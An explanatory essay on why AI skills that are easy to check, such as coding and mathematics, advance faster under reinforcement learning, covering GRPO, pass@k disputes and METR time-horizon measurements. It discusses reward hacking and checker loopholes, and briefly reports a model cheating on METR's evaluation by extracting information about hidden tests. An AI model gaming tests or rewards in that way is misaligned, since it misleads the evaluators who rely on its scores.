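# Verifiability of training signals and which AI skills advance fastest

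## What makes a task checkable, and why might it matter which skills come first?

The verifiability of a task is how quickly, cheaply, reliably and objectively someone can check whether an attempt at it succeeded. A finished sudoku takes a minute to check, while historians may still disagree after twenty years about whether a trade treaty was wise. This matters in artificial intelligence because developers now train their most capable systems partly by trial and error. A model attempts a task many times, and training strengthens whatever worked. This requires a way to tell successful attempts from failed ones, which is easy in programming and mathematics but mostly difficult in diplomacy.

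If AI improves fastest at tasks that are easy to check, and if a break-in to a computer system is easier to check than an agreement between rival states, then AI systems may, worryingly, become good at break-ins well before they are much use in diplomacy.

### Training by imitation and training by trial

Developers first pretrain a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, on an enormous body of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers so that it predicts each next fragment of the text a little better. Next comes supervised finetuning, in which the model learns to copy good answers to example questions. In both stages, the model has human text to imitate.

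In reinforcement learning, the model learns without a text to imitate. It makes an attempt, which is one complete try at a task, from the prompt to the final answer or the final state of whatever it was working on. A checker, which papers usually call a "verifier", decides whether the attempt succeeded. The checker can be a program, a person or another model. Its verdict becomes a reward, a number that rates the attempt, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to repeat what it did in attempts that scored well.

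The source of the reward makes a big difference. Suppose the prompt asks for a condolence letter to a colleague. No program can mark such a letter right or wrong, so developers show people pairs of letters, ask which they prefer, and train a second model to predict their choices. The second model's score for each new letter is the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

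Suppose the prompt is a school problem. A baker packs 12 boxes of 8 rolls and then drops 5 rolls, and the model must work out how many are left. A few lines of code compare the model's final number with 91 and give a fixed reward if it matches and nothing if it doesn't, so the reward doesn't depend on anyone's taste. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. *Tulu 3* (Lambert et al., 2024) introduced the method under that name and described it as the RLHF objective with a verification function in place of the preference model. Earlier work had done the same for mathematics alone, and *Tulu 3* extended it to other tasks that a program can mark, including some kinds of instruction following.

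Their run was small, about 10,000 prompts, though the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) treats it as a precursor of later reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. OpenAI had already begun using the same approach in September 2024 with its model o1, according to Simon Willison (2025), a programmer who reviews the field each year. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher who helped found OpenAI, wrote in *2025 LLM Year in Review* (2025) that RLVR had become a major new stage of training by the end of 2025, alongside the three older ones. He credited it with most of that year's progress. The older finetuning stages were short, but objective rewards let developers train for much longer, using computing power they had meant for pretraining.

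### Checking and solving

In his essay *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (July 2025), Jason Wei explains why some tasks suit this method much better than others, starting from the observation that checking an answer and finding one can take very different amounts of work. A sudoku takes a long time to solve because the solver must try many candidates against the constraints, but a quick look along the rows, columns and boxes shows whether a finished grid is right. A team of engineers may need years to write the code behind a site like Instagram, but any layperson can quickly see whether the site works.

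For some tasks, checking an answer takes about as much effort as producing it. To check the sum of two 900-digit numbers, you more or less have to add them again. For other tasks, checking is harder. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a sentence, but finding out whether it benefits a general population would take years. Wei puts many scientific hypotheses in the same class, along with essays that take longer to fact-check than to write.

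Checking the 900-digit sum is no easier than solving it, but it would still make a good training task because a computer does the addition in far less than a second. Training needs a check that takes little work in absolute terms. Whether checking takes less work than solving matters a lot to a person deciding what to delegate, but much less to someone building a training run.

Preparation can also make a task easier to check. A competition mathematics problem is trivial to mark with the answer key in hand. Checking someone else's code by reading it is tedious, but a good set of tests does it in moments, which is how the programming-practice site LeetCode works. Sometimes preparation helps only a little. In Wei's example, someone is asked to name a Dutch footballer. A list of famous ones would help, but an obscure name would still need looking up. So verifiability depends partly on whether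 people have built and paid for ways to check, and some tasks may be uncheckable today only because nobody has written the tests.

### Wei's law and Karpathy's conditions

Wei sums this up as "verifier's law". He argues that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train an AI to solve it, and that AI will eventually solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He breaks verifiability into five properties.

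1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
2. Fast to verify: checking one solution takes a few seconds.
3. Scalable to verify: a checker can handle many solutions at the same time.
4. Low noise: the checker's verdict tracks the real quality of the solution closely.
5. Continuous reward: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from worse to better.

One of Wei's examples has all five properties. AlphaEvolve, a Google system that proposes solutions, scores them and builds on the best, worked on problems like finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven unit hexagons. A program can measure any proposed packing immediately and thousands in parallel, and a smaller outer hexagon is better. The bison diet does badly on nearly all five because it takes years to test, trials are expensive to run in parallel, and participants cheat on their diets. Many tasks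 fall in between. A math answer is either right or wrong, so correct answers can't be ranked against each other, but Wei points out that averaging pass-or-fail results over many examples still gives a graded score.

Wei explains the law by arguing that when checks are fast, plentiful and accurate, a training run can make many small corrections, each carrying a lot of information. This seems right, and it explains why digital skills have advanced faster than physical ones. His other piece of evidence is weaker. He observes that most benchmarks (the standard tests on which developers compare models) are easy to verify, and that AI has so far solved most of them. But he also says that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. That leaves very few well-known tests of hard-to-check skills to compare against, so the record can't show that those skills advanced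 more slowly. He also calls the relationship "proportional", which is more precise than his essay can support, since nobody has a unit for verifiability.

Low noise is probably the property people most often overrate. Tests for code catch only the failures someone thought to test for, even though they look objective. METR, a research group that measures what AI models can do, found that many code changes that pass the SWE-bench benchmark's tests would not be accepted into the project's main code (cited in a comment on the LessWrong post *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*).

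In a November 2025 post, which Willison reproduces, Karpathy called verifiability the most predictive feature of what a neural network can learn to do well. He explained it as the extent to which an AI can "practice" something. The environment must be resettable, so that the model can start again, efficient, so that it can make many attempts, and rewardable, so that an automated process can score each one. A training environment is a task setting, with its tools and checker, built so that a model can try repeatedly.

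The ability to restart a task from the same point is a useful addition to Wei's list. A packing of hexagons can be checked, and the next attempt can start from scratch. A buyer haggling with a supplier learns the exact price within seconds, which is about as objective as a result can be, but can't go back and try another opening offer on a supplier who hasn't heard the last one. Practice therefore requires a stand-in for the supplier, and it matters how closely the stand-in resembles the real person.

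Checkability depends partly on who is attempting the task, though both accounts treat it as a fact about the task. *Three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a trial in which 12 models, released over three years, each made three attempts to reproduce an experiment from a 2018 paper on AI safety. Judged as a whole, almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed, but scores against a list of 14 requirements had been improving since GPT-3.5. The earliest attempts were so far off that a checker would have found almost no difference between them, and someone looking at them in 2023 could easily have concluded that the task was uncheckable. The trial suggests that a task that seems hard to check may become easier to check as models improve. But it covered only one code-heavy task with a known right answer, so it is weak evidence about whether the same will happen with research taste or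 political judgment.

The label "hard to verify" also covers very different problems. *9 kinds of hard-to-verify tasks*, another LessWrong post, compares dividing tasks into easy and hard to verify with dividing birds into ravens and non-ravens. In a reply, one reader singles out tasks that are merely expensive to verify and expects AI to automate them much sooner than the rest. More money can pay for more laboratory trials, but it can't resolve disagreement about what counts as a good answer.

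### Dangerous skills and coordinating skills

A catastrophe-relevant skill is one that could contribute to mass harm or to a loss of human control over AI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found that AI developers' published safety policies set thresholds for abilities such as helping to develop biological weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, replicating autonomously and automating AI research. METR's sample framework, *Safety security framework*, also lists harmful manipulation of people. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* ranks automating AI research as the most worrying ability, because AI that could fully automate this research might bring on every other danger too quickly for anyone to respond.

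A coordination-relevant skill helps people foresee dangers, reach agreements or keep them. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives examples in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025): forecasting tools, automated negotiation that finds deals the parties would otherwise miss, and systems that monitor treaty compliance without revealing either side's secrets.

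Some skills can either cause harm or protect against it, depending a good deal on who has them. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) makes the standard point about cybersecurity that finding a weakness helps both the attacker who exploits it and the defender who patches it. Good security also makes powerful models harder to steal, which *AI Tools for Existential Security* suggests could make it easier for rivals to agree not to race. But tools that help people coordinate can also be misused. Forethought's *Sketches of some defense-favoured coordination tech* warns that tools for confidential dealing could help companies to fix prices, criminals to organise and a small group to plot a coup.

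The order in which AI skills arrive could matter even if they all arrive eventually. *AI Tools for Existential Security* argues that when AI is improving quickly, a few months can separate very different levels of ability, so even a small speed-up could put a protective skill ahead of the danger it protects against. *What's important in AI for epistemics*, an essay on AI as an aid to understanding, gives a personal estimate that the chance of an AI takeover would more than halve if people were going to have well-calibrated beliefs about the risk. That is a guess, and it assumes that people would act on what they learned. The same essay concedes that forecasting by skilled humans, which already exists, has never really caught on, so a helpful AI skill could also go unused even if it arrives in time.

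### The argument in steps

Put as premises and a conclusion, the worry goes like this:

1. Reinforcement learning drives much of the current progress in AI.
2. Reinforcement learning works best on tasks that are easy to check.
3. Catastrophe-relevant skills are, on the whole, easier to check than coordination-relevant skills.
4. So catastrophe-relevant skills will arrive first.

Karpathy's account of 2025 supports premise 1, as does James Tillman's more recent judgment (2026) that long chains of reasoning, which models learn through RLVR, have likely sped up AI progress in general. Premise 2 is a milder form of Wei's law. As premise 2 would predict, Elicit's *What's going on in AI?* reports much more progress on tasks that are easy to verify, but it adds a second condition, that the tasks don't require new ideas.

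The argument depends mostly on premise 3. Hacking is the usual example of a dangerous skill that is easy to check, since a model that thinks it has found a vulnerability can test whether the attack works. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that cyber threats are materialising faster than threats in other domains, and attributes this to the digital setting and the kinds of skill that AI development rewards. Skills that help people coordinate can be harder to check. *What's important in AI for epistemics* notes that forecasts more than a year ahead come with no ground truth to train on, and Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* calls for AI to show sound judgment even where feedback is poor or absent before people hand it strategic decisions. But the premise is about dangerous and helpful skills as whole groups,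 and both groups have exceptions, since experiments in biology are slow and a forecast about next week can be checked next week.

The conclusion needs two further assumptions. The first is that training on checkable tasks doesn't improve performance on uncheckable ones by nearly as much. Improvement that spreads from one kind of task to another is called transfer, and with enough of it, a model trained on code and mathematics might also become a better negotiator. The second is that skills that improve faster also become useful or dangerous sooner. A skill that improves quickly can still come late if it started far behind or has a long way to go before it is dangerous, and a skill that improves slowly can be useful early if people need only a modest amount of it.

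## How does a checked outcome become a skill?

Premise 2 of the argument, that reinforcement learning works best on tasks that are easy to check, follows mostly from the arithmetic of a single training step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a good algorithm to work through. The Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and later used it to train its reasoning model R1, as *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes.

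### One training step

The model gets a question and makes a group of separate attempts at it. It chooses each next fragment of text, or token, partly at random, so the attempts differ. A checker gives every attempt a reward, say 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The algorithm then works out how much better or worse each attempt did than its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

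Here G is the number of attempts in the group, r_i is the reward for attempt i, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the rewards are. A_i is the advantage of attempt i. The algorithm then adjusts the model to make attempts with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

If 2 of 8 attempts at the baker's question reach the correct answer of 91 rolls, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.433. Each pass therefore scores 0.75 / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure scores −0.25 / 0.433, or about −0.58. The scores in a group always add up to zero, so the step moves probability away from the six failures and towards the two passes. A success counts for more when it is rare. If six attempts had passed instead, each pass would have scored only +0.58 and each failure −1.73.

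Every token in an attempt gets the same advantage, so if a correct solution contains a pointless detour, training reinforces the detour too. This evens out only over many attempts, because the same detour also appears in failed ones. *DeepSeekMath* also tried rewarding each step of the reasoning separately, but that requires another model to score the steps. On tasks that last for hours, a single score applies to a very long attempt.

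The full algorithm also limits how far a step can go. For each attempt, it tries to maximise

$$\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\ 1-\varepsilon,\ 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_{KL}$$

where ρ_i is the attempt's probability under the updated model divided by its probability when the model produced it. Because of the clip, the algorithm gains nothing by making a good attempt more than 1+ε times as likely in one go. D_KL measures how far the model has drifted from an earlier copy of itself, and β sets the penalty for drifting.

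DeepSeek applied this to R1-Zero, a version of R1 that it trained by reinforcement learning alone. Each step used 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, and the run lasted 10,400 steps, for a total of about 5.3 million attempts. On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the model's average score for a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The checkers were simple programs that compared a final answer with the answer key or ran code against prepared tests, and they gave a separate reward for correct formatting.

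DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of this run because it had seen them lead to reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without achieving the intended goal. For the finished R1, it used a preference model to train general helpfulness, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because longer training risked reward hacking there too. DeepSeek therefore used the same algorithm for 10,400 steps of training against a program and 400 against a preference model. This comparison illustrates premise 2 fairly directly, though it isn't a controlled experiment.

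### When every attempt fails

If all 8 attempts fail, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. (The standard deviation is zero too, and *OR Else* (2026) explains that a small constant in the divisor prevents division by zero.) The same happens if all 8 pass. *RePO* (2025) points out that GRPO therefore loses much of its signal on tasks that are far too easy or far too hard.

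This is expensive for hard tasks. If the model succeeds on 1% of its attempts, the chance that a group of 8 contains no success is 0.99 to the power of 8, or about 92%. With 16 attempts the chance is 85%, and with 64, as in *DeepSeekMath*, it is still about 53%. At a 50% success rate, fewer than 1 group in 100 is wasted. Most of the money a developer spends training a model on a hard task therefore goes to generating and checking failures, which is practical only if checks are cheap.

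A lone success among 8 attempts scores about +2.65. Some researchers want to stop dividing by the standard deviation, because the division gives extra weight to questions on which nearly all attempts had the same result. But *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that this change also weakens the signal from rare successes, which may be the most valuable. Without the division, the lone success would score only +0.875.

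A model can get past this barrier if it has easier problems to learn from first. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, a theoretical paper with small synthetic experiments, argues that when a training set runs smoothly from easy to hard, mastering each level makes the next one learnable. When there are sharp gaps in difficulty, progress stalls for a long time and then jumps. A developer therefore needs a checker and plenty of tasks at the right difficulty, and school mathematics and programming exercises already provide both.

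### When the checker makes mistakes

Harder tasks need more accurate checkers, because when few attempts are right, even a small error rate can mean that most rewarded attempts are wrong. Suppose 2% of attempts at a task are right, and the checker passes all of these plus 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 attempts, it passes 20 right ones and 49 of the 980 wrong ones, so about 71% of the rewarded attempts are wrong. If half the attempts were right, under 5% of those rewarded by the same checker would be wrong.

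Training can still go in the right direction. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that GRPO makes sound reasoning more likely if it leads to a passing answer more often than unsound reasoning does. The proof assumes large groups that contain both passes and failures. The same algebra works for a noisy checker. In the example, right attempts always pass and wrong ones pass 5% of the time, so in a large group a right attempt scores about +3.67, while wrong attempts average slightly below zero.

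But each of the 49 wrong attempts that slipped through also scored +3.67. If they were scattered accidents, similar attempts will mostly fail next time and lose what they gained. If they all relied on one trick that the checker never catches, training will reinforce that trick as strongly as a right answer, and the trick starts with 49 rewarded attempts against 20 for right answers. A checker's error rate probably matters less than whether the model can reliably repeat what fooled it, so a checker with random faults is safer to train on than one with a small but consistent loophole.

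### The five properties in the calculation

Each of Wei's five properties corresponds to part of this calculation. Objective truth means that the reward r_i depends on the attempt rather than on who grades it. If two graders would give the same condolence letter different rewards, its advantage depends partly on which grader scored it. Low noise means a large difference between how often right attempts pass and how often wrong ones do (100% against 5% in the example), and the proof by Wen and colleagues depends on that difference being positive.

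Scalability limits G and the number of questions per step, and speed limits the number of steps. R1-Zero made 8,192 attempts at a time, enough for 16 steps, so the whole run needed about 650 rounds of checking. If each round had taken a week, the run would have lasted more than twelve years.

Continuous reward affects the standard deviation. When a checker can only pass or fail, eight failures all get the same score, so the standard deviation is zero. A graded score picks out the least bad failure, and the model can learn from it. R1-Zero did very well without continuous reward, so it is probably the easiest of the five to do without. Continuous reward can also backfire, because dividing by the standard deviation rescales any spread in scores to the same size. If a grader gives eight equally good letters marks between 7.1 and 7.3 more or less at random, the advantages are as large as if the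 letters had ranged from dreadful to superb.

### New abilities or more reliable ones?

GRPO can reinforce only attempts that the model has made. Some researchers conclude that RLVR only makes a model more reliable at what it could already sometimes do. If they are right, checkable rewards speed up progress only in skills that the model has already partly learned in pretraining.

The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. Pass@1 shows how reliable the model is, and pass@256 gives a rough idea of what is within its reach at all. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared trained models with the base models they started from, in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The trained models won when k was small, but as k rose into the tens or hundreds, the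 base models caught up and overtook them. In one experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems:

| Problems | Model | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used in training | Before | 9.9% | 67.2% |
| Used in training | After 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% |
| Held back for testing | Before | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| Held back for testing | After 450 steps | 28.3% | 63.9% |

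On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once. After reinforcement learning, it solved 19, all among those 23. Six reinforcement learning algorithms, including GRPO, gave similar results, so the pattern isn't specific to GRPO. Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate the written reasoning of a stronger one, instead raised the score at every k, the number of attempts allowed per problem.

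Wen and colleagues replied that base models were getting credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 blind guesses would include the right one about 64% of the time. They therefore counted an attempt only if its answer was right and a judge model (a language model that grades another model's output) also rated its reasoning as sound. On ordinary pass@k, their 32-billion-parameter base model caught up with its trained version, as before. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and 2025 up to 1,024 attempts. The effect was less clear on two easier mathematics benchmarks, and a third, which included a lot of physics, showed no improvement. In programming, where a guess rarely passes the tests, another trained model beat its base on most versions of the benchmark LiveCodeBench.

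The point about guessing is a good one, but Yue and colleagues had partly anticipated it. They read the base model's solutions to the hardest AIME problems it had solved and found at least one sound solution for five of the six, though that is a tiny sample. Wen and colleagues covered far more solutions, but they used a judge model that can make mistakes, which they name as a key limitation. The programming results are harder to explain away, but they conflict, since Yue and colleagues found that the base model overtook the trained models in programming too. The two groups tested different trained models, so the details of training probably matter a good deal.

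One such detail is how long training lasts. *ProRL* (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) reports that prolonged training can uncover strategies that base models can't reach "even under extensive sampling", which challenges the view that reinforcement learning only amplifies abilities the base model already has.

Both sides had been reading crossings off graphs without testing whether chance could explain them. Yang (2026) ran that test on the ProRL model and several others in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*. At the usual limits on answer length, only one of nine public models showed a statistically supported crossing, and that narrow result didn't survive a correction for testing many models. The crossings may still be real, because the test had only about a 21% chance of detecting the loss that Yang estimated for ProRL in that set-up. The length limits also distorted the comparison,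 because each unfinished attempt counted as wrong. At the tightest limit on one set of problems, a base model ran out of space on 30.6% of its attempts, compared with 12.2% for a trained version.

Yang then gave four models much more space and 1,060 competition problems, checked for overlap with other sets. The two models with 1.5 billion parameters beat their bases at one attempt but fell behind with more attempts. One of them, ProRL, was 11.4 points ahead at one attempt and 2.1 points behind at 128, so prolonged training hadn't prevented the loss, at least in competition mathematics. The results didn't support a loss for either of the two models with 7 billion parameters, one of which Wen and colleagues had found to improve in programming.

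Yang also examined individual problems. The base model solved two AIME problems equally often, in 14 of 128 attempts each. After ProRL's training, the model solved one of them in 105 attempts and the other in none. Across the models, most hard problems became easier, and the losses at high k came from 2% to 3% of the problems the base model could solve. On these, the trained model had settled on a single wrong answer, often one that had already been the base model's most common mistake.

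Training can teach a model to solve new problems while making it fail at others it could solve before. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, followed problems that a base model had failed in all 256 attempts. Some became solvable early in training, but a larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. The researchers attribute this to wasted updates on problems the model can already solve. If the model solves a problem in 1 of 8 attempts, it is practically certain to solve it at least once in 256, so more training on that problem can't raise pass@256 and only narrows the range of answers the model tries. Between the fifth and the twentieth pass through the training data, average pass@1 on two hard benchmarks rose from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

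Updating the model only on problems where all 8 attempts had failed raised its pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks. Under GRPO, those groups of failures would have produced no update. This method scored each failure −1 regardless of the rest of its group, which pushed the model away from what it had just tried. A group of failures is therefore useless under GRPO, but not under every method that uses the same checker.

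Other work mostly fits this mixed picture. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) reports that GRPO training lost 6.3% of the problems the base model could solve and gained 5.4% new ones. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter model gained 2.1 points with one attempt per problem but lost 3.4 with 64. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) found in a token-by-token comparison that training mostly reorders tokens that were already plausible under the base model. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) similarly reports that in arithmetic, training changed the model's output without reshaping its internal representations of errors.

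The most encouraging evidence for new abilities comes from agents, which work through a task in many steps. In *KARL* (2026), a trained agent's best result from 2 attempts beat its base model's best from 16, and it solved some prompts that had gone unsolved before. But a base model with a 1% success rate would fail all 16 attempts about 85% of the time, so it may already have had some of these abilities and rarely shown them.

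As of 2026, RLVR seems able to expand what a model can do, but not consistently. In competition mathematics, most of the gain is in reliability. Most of these experiments used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, so their results may not generalize to the much larger training runs inside the leading companies.

Reliability matters more than the dispute might suggest. A user who can easily check answers can run a base model 256 times and keep whatever passes, but other users need the first answer to be right. Reliability also compounds, so a small improvement on each step can look very much like a new ability from the outside. If all 20 steps of a task must succeed, a model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes about 12% of tasks, and one that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 82%.

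A checker can't do much for a skill if the model never succeeds at it. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary RLVR makes a model better at producing solutions it can already find, and that reaching new ones takes other methods, such as distillation, search, tools or a better sequence of training problems. Verifiability therefore speeds up a skill most when the model already has some success at it from pretraining, as it does in code and mathematics, where it has a great deal of human work to imitate.

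## How far ahead are AI systems on tasks that are easy to check?

If easy checking makes training much more productive, AI systems should be noticeably better at tasks that are easy to check than at other tasks. Ordinary test scores can't show how much better, because 80% on a programming test isn't equivalent to 80% on a law exam. To put both kinds of task on one scale, researchers often measure how long each task takes a skilled person.

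### Time horizons

A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR pays professionals to do software tasks, records how long they take, and gives the same tasks to a model. (For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate of the time.) It then fits a curve of roughly this form to the results:

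$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\log_2 h - \log_2 t)}}$$

Here t is the time the task takes a person, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. On METR's tasks β averages about 0.6, so each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8. A model with a two-hour horizon would succeed at about 86% of 15-minute tasks and 14% of 16-hour tasks. Its 80% horizon would be about 24 minutes.

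The horizon describes how difficult a task the model can manage, not how long the model works, since models usually finish much sooner than people do. A 50% horizon also doesn't mean that the model has an even chance of success on every task. On tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

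In January 2026, METR put the time horizon at about 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 320 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. It estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months since 2019. These values are approximate because METR later corrected a statistical mistake that affected them. The estimates are also least certain for the best models. Timothy B. Lee (2026) points out in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks, and that its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a range of 5 to 66 hours. Since May 2026, METR has called any value above 16 hours unreliable.

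Nearly all of METR's tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In the AXRP podcast interview *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, Rein says this is partly because METR worries most about dangers in these fields and developers concentrate on them. He also says that programs can verify the results, whereas it's really hard to write code that can tell whether fiction is good.

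### Nine benchmarks compared

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (July 2025) checked whether the trend held outside METR's own tasks. It used nine existing benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some indication of how long the tasks take people. Where scores existed for individual tasks, or for easy, medium and hard groups of tasks, METR could estimate the horizon h and β. Where only an overall score existed, METR assumed β was 0.6 and calculated the horizon that would produce that score. This estimate can be very inaccurate when a model's horizon is far from the typical task length, and METR describes any single benchmark's result as fairly noisy. For self-driving, METR used a separate method and Tesla's data.

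| Domain | 50% horizon, 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Software, competition mathematics, science questions | 50 to 200 minutes or more | 2 to 6 months |
| Operating a computer or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |

Even a hundredfold gap can close quickly when horizons double every few months. A fiftyfold gap is 5.6 doublings, or just under two years at four months each, and METR also put computer use about two years behind. Poor mouse control may explain part of the gap. The paper introducing OSWorld, a benchmark in which models work from pictures of the screen, traced 75% of failures to inaccurate clicks. But models did about as badly on WebArena, where they could read the structure of a web page directly.

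This gap is very weak evidence about checkability, because programs score the computer-use benchmarks too. The study mostly compares checkable tasks with one another and finds that they differ by a factor of up to 100. Something besides checkability must therefore matter a great deal, perhaps the supply of training data or the demand for the skill. Self-driving, the only entry that doesn't come from a benchmark, improved most slowly, but driving differs from coding in so many ways that this is weak evidence about the effect of any one difference.

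*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (November 2026) still relies on the 2025 figures to compare computer use with software. A newer comparison across fields gives scores instead of horizons. In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) tested models in 11 fields, from chip design to law, and the best model scored 12%. Every model scored zero in law and only one scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*, a report on a Turkish technology site. These scores don't establish that models do worse where success is harder to define, because 14 different start-ups wrote the tasks and the law tasks may simply be harder. A zero also doesn't show whether a model missed narrowly or badly.

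### Software that a model can test for itself

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research gives a much more direct estimate in *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*. He considers software tasks that are easy and cheap to check and need no ideas beyond what is already on the internet. He guesses that the 50% horizon on these tasks is about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, and thinks a factor well over 100 is plausible. He had expected a factor of about 4.

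As of March 2026, he estimated the horizon on such tasks at between a month and several years of human work. The two estimates are roughly consistent, since twenty times METR's 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 is 240 hours, or six 40-hour weeks, which is near the bottom of his range. He thinks the tasks that models complete 90% of the time are far shorter.

AI systems do much better on easily checked tasks than on METR's suite, even though programs score METR's tasks too. Greenblatt's explanation is that easy checks help both during development and when the model is in use. Developers can train on them and use them to decide which changes to their models are improvements. The finished model can then write its own tests, run them, fix what failed and continue for as long as someone pays for the computing.

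Self-testing helps especially on long tasks. If a project has 200 steps and a model gets each one right 90% of the time, it will almost never complete all 200 without a mistake. But if a test catches every mistake and the model can try each step up to three times, a step fails only once in a thousand, and the model completes about 82% of projects. The true gain is smaller, because actual tests miss some mistakes and a confused model may well repeat its own. The example still shows why Greenblatt expects each doubling of the horizon on these tasks to come more easily than the last, since extra length adds much less difficulty once a model reliably notices and repairs its errors.

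He sorts tasks into three levels:

1. Tasks that the model can easily and cheaply check while it works.
2. Tasks that developers can readily check in training or testing, but that the model can't easily check for itself.
3. Tasks that are harder for anyone to check.

Many of METR's tasks probably belong at the second level, since METR has the scoring program and the model doesn't. (When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the model sometimes cheated by extracting information about the hidden tests, and the resulting horizon depended heavily on how METR treated the cheating.) Election forecasting is similar, because a developer can score a model's forecasts against past results, but the model can't test its forecast of the next election.

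Greenblatt thinks models lose far more ability from being unable to check their own work than from developers also being unable to check it easily. If he's right, much of the lead on checkable tasks comes from models checking their work as they go, rather than from training. That complicates premise 2 of the argument, which is only about training. It also means a skill could be easy to train and still lag because the model can't check its work during the task.

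He based this partly on his own tests. He wrote a scaffold, a program that gives a model its instructions, coordinates its work and keeps it going, and tried it on two software projects that he thought would take people 3 to 30 person-years. He spent an hour or two writing guidance, and later reminded the AI of its priorities and nudged it to continue. He judged that it did 3 to 12 months of useful work. One result beat or nearly beat a large commercial program in some respects, but had bugs and missing features. The other looked likely to end up mostly worse than the best free alternative. The code quality was low. He also drew on other people's demonstrations, including a C compiler that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself.

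The factor of 20 is a guess based on a few projects he picked himself. Measuring it would take a large sample of such tasks, with human completion times and a proper count of failures. He doesn't say what his projects were, so nobody else can check his estimates of how long they would take people. His account of the two mechanisms is persuasive, but the number could easily be several times too high or too low.

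Some of the gap also comes from his restricting the tasks to ones that need few new ideas. Another of his runs suggests how much this matters. He gave the same set-up an AI research task that was easy and inexpensive to check but that people had already optimised heavily. The AI made between a few days' and a little over a week's progress, by the standard of a strong professional. It was poor at finding ideas and choosing which to pursue, and it spent most of its time on small adjustments. So even among tasks that were all easy to check, its output ranged from about a week's work to many months' worth.

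### Research work inside AI companies

AI research includes tasks that are easy to check and tasks that are hard to check, and METR now tests both. When METR evaluated Claude Opus 5.5 in September 2026, it used a version of the NanoGPT Speedrun, a contest to train a small language model quickly, which can be scored by time. It also used a dataset of conceptual arguments with ratings of their quality, which require judgment.

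*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, reports METR's next set of results. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of coverage by MIT Technology Review. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The theory predicts this pattern, which appears here within a single field, where models were trained on much the same literature for both kinds of task.

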